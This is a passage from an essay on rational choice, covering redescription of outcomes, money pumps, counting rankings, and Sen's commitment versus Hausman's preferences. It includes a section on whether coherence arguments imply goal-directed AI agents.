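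To separate such cases, Broome proposes that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If staying at home really is cowardly when the alternative is the mountains, Maurice has a reason to distinguish it from an ordinary evening at home. Fiat shares bring the same return whatever else is for sale, so Herb has no such reason, and his preferences still form a cycle.

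This makes transitivity a real restriction again, but it requires judging which preferences are reasonable, which decision theory was supposed to avoid. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (2009), first published in 1993, Broome calls anyone who thinks that no single preference can be irrational a Humean, after the philosopher David Hume. Moderate Humeans, who include most decision theorists, also think that some combinations of preferences are irrational, while extreme Humeans do not. Broome argues that the moderate position is untenable because a Humean without a rule about the content of preferences can excuse any pattern of choices by redescribing the outcomes, and anyone who accepts such a rule is no longer a Humean.

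Filipović doubts that anyone could apply the rule. Suppose Maurice says instead that he would spend the evening watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly watching it after turning down real ones. If this feeling makes his evening worse, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat doesn't make his purchase worse. Broome would need a list of the feelings that count. If the list left out a feeling that matters to Maurice, he could reasonably ask why he should ignore it.

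Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, defends the moderate Humean. Decision theory starts from a description of the options and assumes that it includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice may describe his evening as "home" or as "home, as a coward", but he can't call both descriptions complete. If "home" is complete, his preferences are inconsistent. Mamou leaves the choice of description to a separate theory, which someone still has to develop. Filipović objects that Herb also cares about what else is for sale, so a complete description of his options would make his preferences consistent too.

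The philosopher James Dreier suggests looking at a person's other preferences. If cowardice explains Maurice's choices, he must prefer an evening at home without cowardice to a trip to the mountains. Nobody can offer him that choice, because offering him the mountains makes staying at home cowardly, but he can imagine it. If he has no such preference, or never noticed the cycle, Dreier considers him irrational.

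Herb might pass this test as well, as Filipović points out. He would then be peculiar rather than inconsistent, which seems an acceptable result. Dreier's test still rules something out, because a redescription now has to be true of the person it excuses. We may even be able to check it without relying on imagination. If Maurice could decide which invitation to receive, he should prefer a choice between home and Rome to a choice between home and the mountains. (He might, of course, think it cowardly to dodge the invitation.)

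Maurice can still lose money even if his options are redescribed so that his preferences are consistent. Suppose he has a ticket to the mountains. He pays to exchange it for Rome, then pays again to stay at home. A trader now offers him the mountains, which makes staying at home cowardly, so he pays a third time and gets his original ticket back. Broome compares this to stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him. The trader took something from Maurice by making the offer, and consistent preferences could not have prevented that.

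That clears Maurice of irrationality, but Filipović sees a problem for the theory. Money pumps were supposed to show why preferences should be transitive, yet Maurice's preferences are transitive and he loses money in the same way. Filipović would rather describe outcomes only by what people can exchange, such as a trip or a share, and accept that preferences don't always have to be transitive. Maurice could then avoid the cycle of trades by taking the first option that is good enough, but he might end up in the mountains when he could have gone to Rome, only because someone mentioned the mountains first.

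### Fixing what utility depends on

Economists usually decide in advance what utility may depend on. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, utility could depend only on the two people's payments, which is why some students could fail the test.

Once the descriptions are fixed, consistency rules out most patterns of choice when there are many options. With three options, a person can choose from the three pairs in eight ways, and only two of these are cycles, which fit no ranking. With ten options, there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion ways to choose, and only about one in ten million of these fits a ranking.

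The essay *a simple toy coherence theorem* applies the same idea to agents that act over several steps and care only about where they end up. Suppose the chess player can switch between Aarhus, Bergen and Cork until entries close, and cares only about where she finally plays. On the last day she would switch from Aarhus to Cork, from Cork to Bergen, and from Bergen to Aarhus. In each case she could have any of the three, so the one she chooses must be at least as good as the others. Since she chooses each tournament once, a utility function fits her choices only if it gives all three the same number.

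If every switch costs $25 and she also likes to have more money at the end, no function fits. Suppose she has $1,000 on the last day, whichever tournament she has entered. Her three switches imply that:

- Cork with $975 is at least as good as Aarhus with $1,000.
- Bergen with $975 is at least as good as Cork with $1,000.
- Aarhus with $975 is at least as good as Bergen with $1,000.

Bergen with $1,000 is better than Bergen with $975, and the same goes for Cork. Read from the last line to the first, the chain implies that Aarhus with $975 is better than Aarhus with $1,000, which contradicts her preference for more money.

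The theorem depends on the restriction. If utility could also depend on what happens at each step, we could reward every switch she makes, and any behavior would be optimal again. The proof also assumes that the result of each action is certain and that she always knows her current position.

The axioms don't justify the restriction. It is an assumption about what she wants, and it may be false, since she might enjoy switching. But with this assumption, her choices can show that the theory is wrong, and a theorist who then adds a motive can check whether it predicts anything new. For example, the guest's dislike of seeming greedy lowered the utility of the largest slice by 2.5. If his host adds a bigger slice, worth 4, the same penalty lowers it to 1.5, so he should take the slice worth 3, which is no longer the largest. Assigning a separate utility to every slice on every menu fits his past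 choices equally well, but it doesn't predict what he will choose from a new menu.

### How many rankings does it take?

An observer who doesn't know what the options are can't judge whether an added motive is sensible, but he can still count the rankings needed to explain the choices, as Kalai and colleagues did for the slices of cake. If one ranking is enough, the choices are consistent in the ordinary sense. The more rankings he needs, the less the explanation is worth.

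With N options, N rankings can explain anything. Put a different option first in each, and whatever a player picks, some ranking has it on top. Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 are always enough:

1. Find an option that she does not choose when all N are available, and call it b.
2. For each of the other N − 1 options, write a ranking with that option first and b second.
3. If she chooses anything other than b from a menu, the ranking that starts with her choice explains it.
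4. If she chooses b, the menu can't be the full one, so some option x is missing. In the ranking that starts with x, b is the best option on the menu.

As the number of options N grows, the share of choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks toward zero. So if three rankings explain someone's choices among 100 options, those choices have a regularity that hardly any pattern has.

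Two rankings are enough to explain some choices made from mixed motives. Suppose a player takes the most honorable offer unless it pays less than $3,000, in which case she takes the best-paid one. An honorable offer pays $2,000, a fairly honorable one $5,000 and a dishonorable one $8,000. If only the last two are available, she picks the $5,000 offer. If the $2,000 offer is also available, it is the most honorable but pays too little, so she takes the $8,000 offer. Adding an offer that she refuses changes her choice between the other two, but a ranking by honor and a ranking by money explain all her choices.

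A small count doesn't show that the rankings are anyone's motives, however. Choosing the second best of N options takes log₂ N rankings, rounded up to a whole number. With four slices of cake, two are enough:

- large, huge, small, medium
- medium, small, huge, large

Nobody ranks cake like this, but whatever the menu, one of these rankings has the second-largest available slice on top. With all four slices available, the first ranking explains why the guest takes the large one. If the huge slice is gone, the second explains why he takes the medium one.

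A sensible rule can also need many rankings. Suppose a voter always picks the middle candidate on the left-right spectrum from those standing. Kalai and colleagues prove bounds that imply this rule needs between 41 and 91 rankings when there are 100 candidates. The voter is probably balancing two opposite concerns in every choice, not switching among dozens of rankings. Kalai and colleagues accept that once we know what someone cares about, we should include it in the description of the options, even if a few rankings would fit the choices. Their count is for observers who know only what was chosen from which options.

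### Does coherence change how agents behave?

Some readers concluded from Yudkowsky's case for coherence that a capable AI would pursue its goals relentlessly, and Shah argued against this inference. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's argument to two premises: any behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is goal-directed. Maximizing a utility function therefore doesn't make an agent goal-directed.

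Grace accepts that any behavior could be coherent but argues that coherence still makes a difference. Arguments for coherence can make some behavior more likely, even if they rule none out. An agent may also be incoherent given what it actually wants, even if its actions would fit some utility function.

Grace gives the example of two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there. In the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars stand still, but the second couple have a reason to settle their dispute and will probably drive off eventually.

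In another of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership that is no better than the first. The program might have wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it only wants a good membership and a low price, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards. That gives both the program and the people who built it a reason to change how it chooses.

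Grace describes three ways this pressure could work. Agents may correct themselves, designers or a selection process may correct them, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also suggests that competition may favor agents that we can model as maximizing an objective, even if nobody designed them that way. But it adds that maximizing expected utility exactly would take unlimited computing power, so real agents have a reason not to do it.

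Coherence alone wouldn't determine what a reformed agent wants. Grace expects it to want roughly what it wanted before, with less conflict. If an agent trades a red ball for anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to come to want one particular sequence of trades. It will probably also pursue its goals more effectively because it wastes less. An agent that always trades at fifteen on Tuesdays and ten on other days is already coherent, so it isn't under the same pressure to change. Its owner may still want to change it if she would never give more than thirteen blue balls for a red one herself.

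Grace presents these as plausible hypotheses and admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. People still choose inconsistently in Allais's case, even though evolution could have corrected this over hundreds of thousands of years. An agent may also be able to avoid losses without completing its preferences, as Thornley argued. Grace's reply also depends on preferences that exist apart from behavior, so it doesn't cover a creature with only a tendency to twitch, which has nothing inside it that could conflict with the twitching.

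*A simple toy coherence theorem* takes the opposite view, that coherence concerns only the preferences an agent reveals in its choices. If so, answering Shah requires restricting what utility depends on. Grace's answer doesn't need that restriction, but it needs evidence about what goes on inside the agent.

### Keeping a promise

The economist Amartya Sen makes nearly the opposite objection to the single ranking, that it leaves too much out. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he criticizes economists for using one ranking to describe what a person chooses, what she wants and what is good for her. Sen thinks someone for whom these three never differed might be consistent but would be a bit of a fool.

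Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If the thought of other people's torture makes you ill and you try to stop it, you act from sympathy, and you will feel better if you succeed. If the thought doesn't make you worse off, but you think torture is wrong and try to stop it, you act from commitment. In the clearest cases, a committed person knowingly chooses something that is worse for her than another available option.

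In one of Sen's stories, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that this is unfair, but says he would have taken the small one himself. The second asks why he is complaining, since he got the small apple. If the first boy would have chosen it out of sympathy, because he enjoys seeing his friend eat the large one, he has lost nothing. But if he would have chosen it only out of good manners, his anger makes sense.

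Adding a share of the other person's payoff to one's own, as the altruists in the prisoner's dilemma did, represents sympathy well. Commitment is harder to represent. Suppose the chess player promises a friend that she will play in Cork, and then Aarhus invites her. Aarhus would be worth 10 to her and Cork 7, counting everything that affects her own welfare, including any guilt about breaking the promise. If she still goes to Cork, she may, in Sen's terms, be acting against her own preference.

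The philosopher Daniel Hausman denies this in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). He treats a preference as a total comparison of the options, based on every reason the person recognizes, including promises and rules. On this view, the player prefers keeping her promise in Cork to breaking it in Aarhus, and she acts on that preference.

In this case Hausman and Sen disagree only about how to use the word "preference". Both can accept that she would be better off in Aarhus, that she goes to Cork because she promised, and that her choice is poor evidence of what is good for her. Hausman's usage suits anyone who wants to predict her choice, because a ranking that left out the promise would wrongly predict Aarhus. Sen's usage is a reminder that the ranking that predicts her choice doesn't measure her welfare, a point Hausman also insists on.

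We should represent the promise in a utility function by subtracting something for breaking it rather than adding something for keeping it. If breaking it subtracts 5, Aarhus is worth 5 and Cork is worth 7, so she goes to Cork. If her friend releases her from the promise, Aarhus is worth 10 again and she goes there. If keeping a promise added 5 instead, promising and then going to Cork would be worth 12, while going to Aarhus without having promised would be worth only 10. She would then have a reason to make promises just for the pleasure of keeping them.

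There is a substantive disagreement about whether she weighs the promise at all. If the penalty for breaking it is 5, she will break it once Aarhus raises its fee enough to add more than 2 to her utility. Someone who treats a promise as a rule may not consider the fee, however large it is. Hausman can still fit her choices by using a much larger penalty or a ranking that puts promises before everything else. But if she never compared the fee with the promise, the total comparison summarizes her decision without explaining how she reached it.

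Rules can also conflict with a single utility function over complete outcomes. Suppose that if she keeps a promise on Monday, she will be unable to keep two others later in the week. On Sunday she prefers the week with one broken promise to the week with two. On Monday she refuses to break the first promise. Her ranking of the same two weeks has reversed, like that of the player who plans to study and then plays games. We can restore consistency by treating a promise she breaks now as different from one she will break later, but then we are redescribing outcomes again.

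In later work Sen goes further and argues that people sometimes act on goals that are not their own. An airline passenger enjoying the sun lowers the window shade when his neighbor asks him to, so that the neighbor can see a computer game better, although the passenger thinks the game is a waste of time. Hausman can reply that the passenger prefers doing as his neighbor asks to refusing. That seems right but incomplete. The passenger doesn't care whether the neighbor plays well and wouldn't have lowered the shade unasked, so his utility has to depend on the request and his response to it, as well as on the result.

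The more a total comparison depends on such details, the closer it comes to Shah's recipe, so we need evidence of the person's reasons from outside the choice we are explaining. *Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2023) shows how such evidence helps, using the example of a person who would rather be selfish but wants an excuse. He can claim to like risk if the only alternative is a safer option that benefits others, or claim to be cautious if the only alternative is a riskier one. When both are available, neither excuse works, because someone who liked risk would choose the riskier donation and someone cautious would choose the safer one. He may then give after all.

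One ranking fits all three choices if we distinguish selfishness with an excuse from selfishness without one. But his choices from the two shorter menus would have led us to expect him to choose selfishly from the longer one too. To predict that he might give, we would have to know that he wants both the money and an excuse for keeping it.
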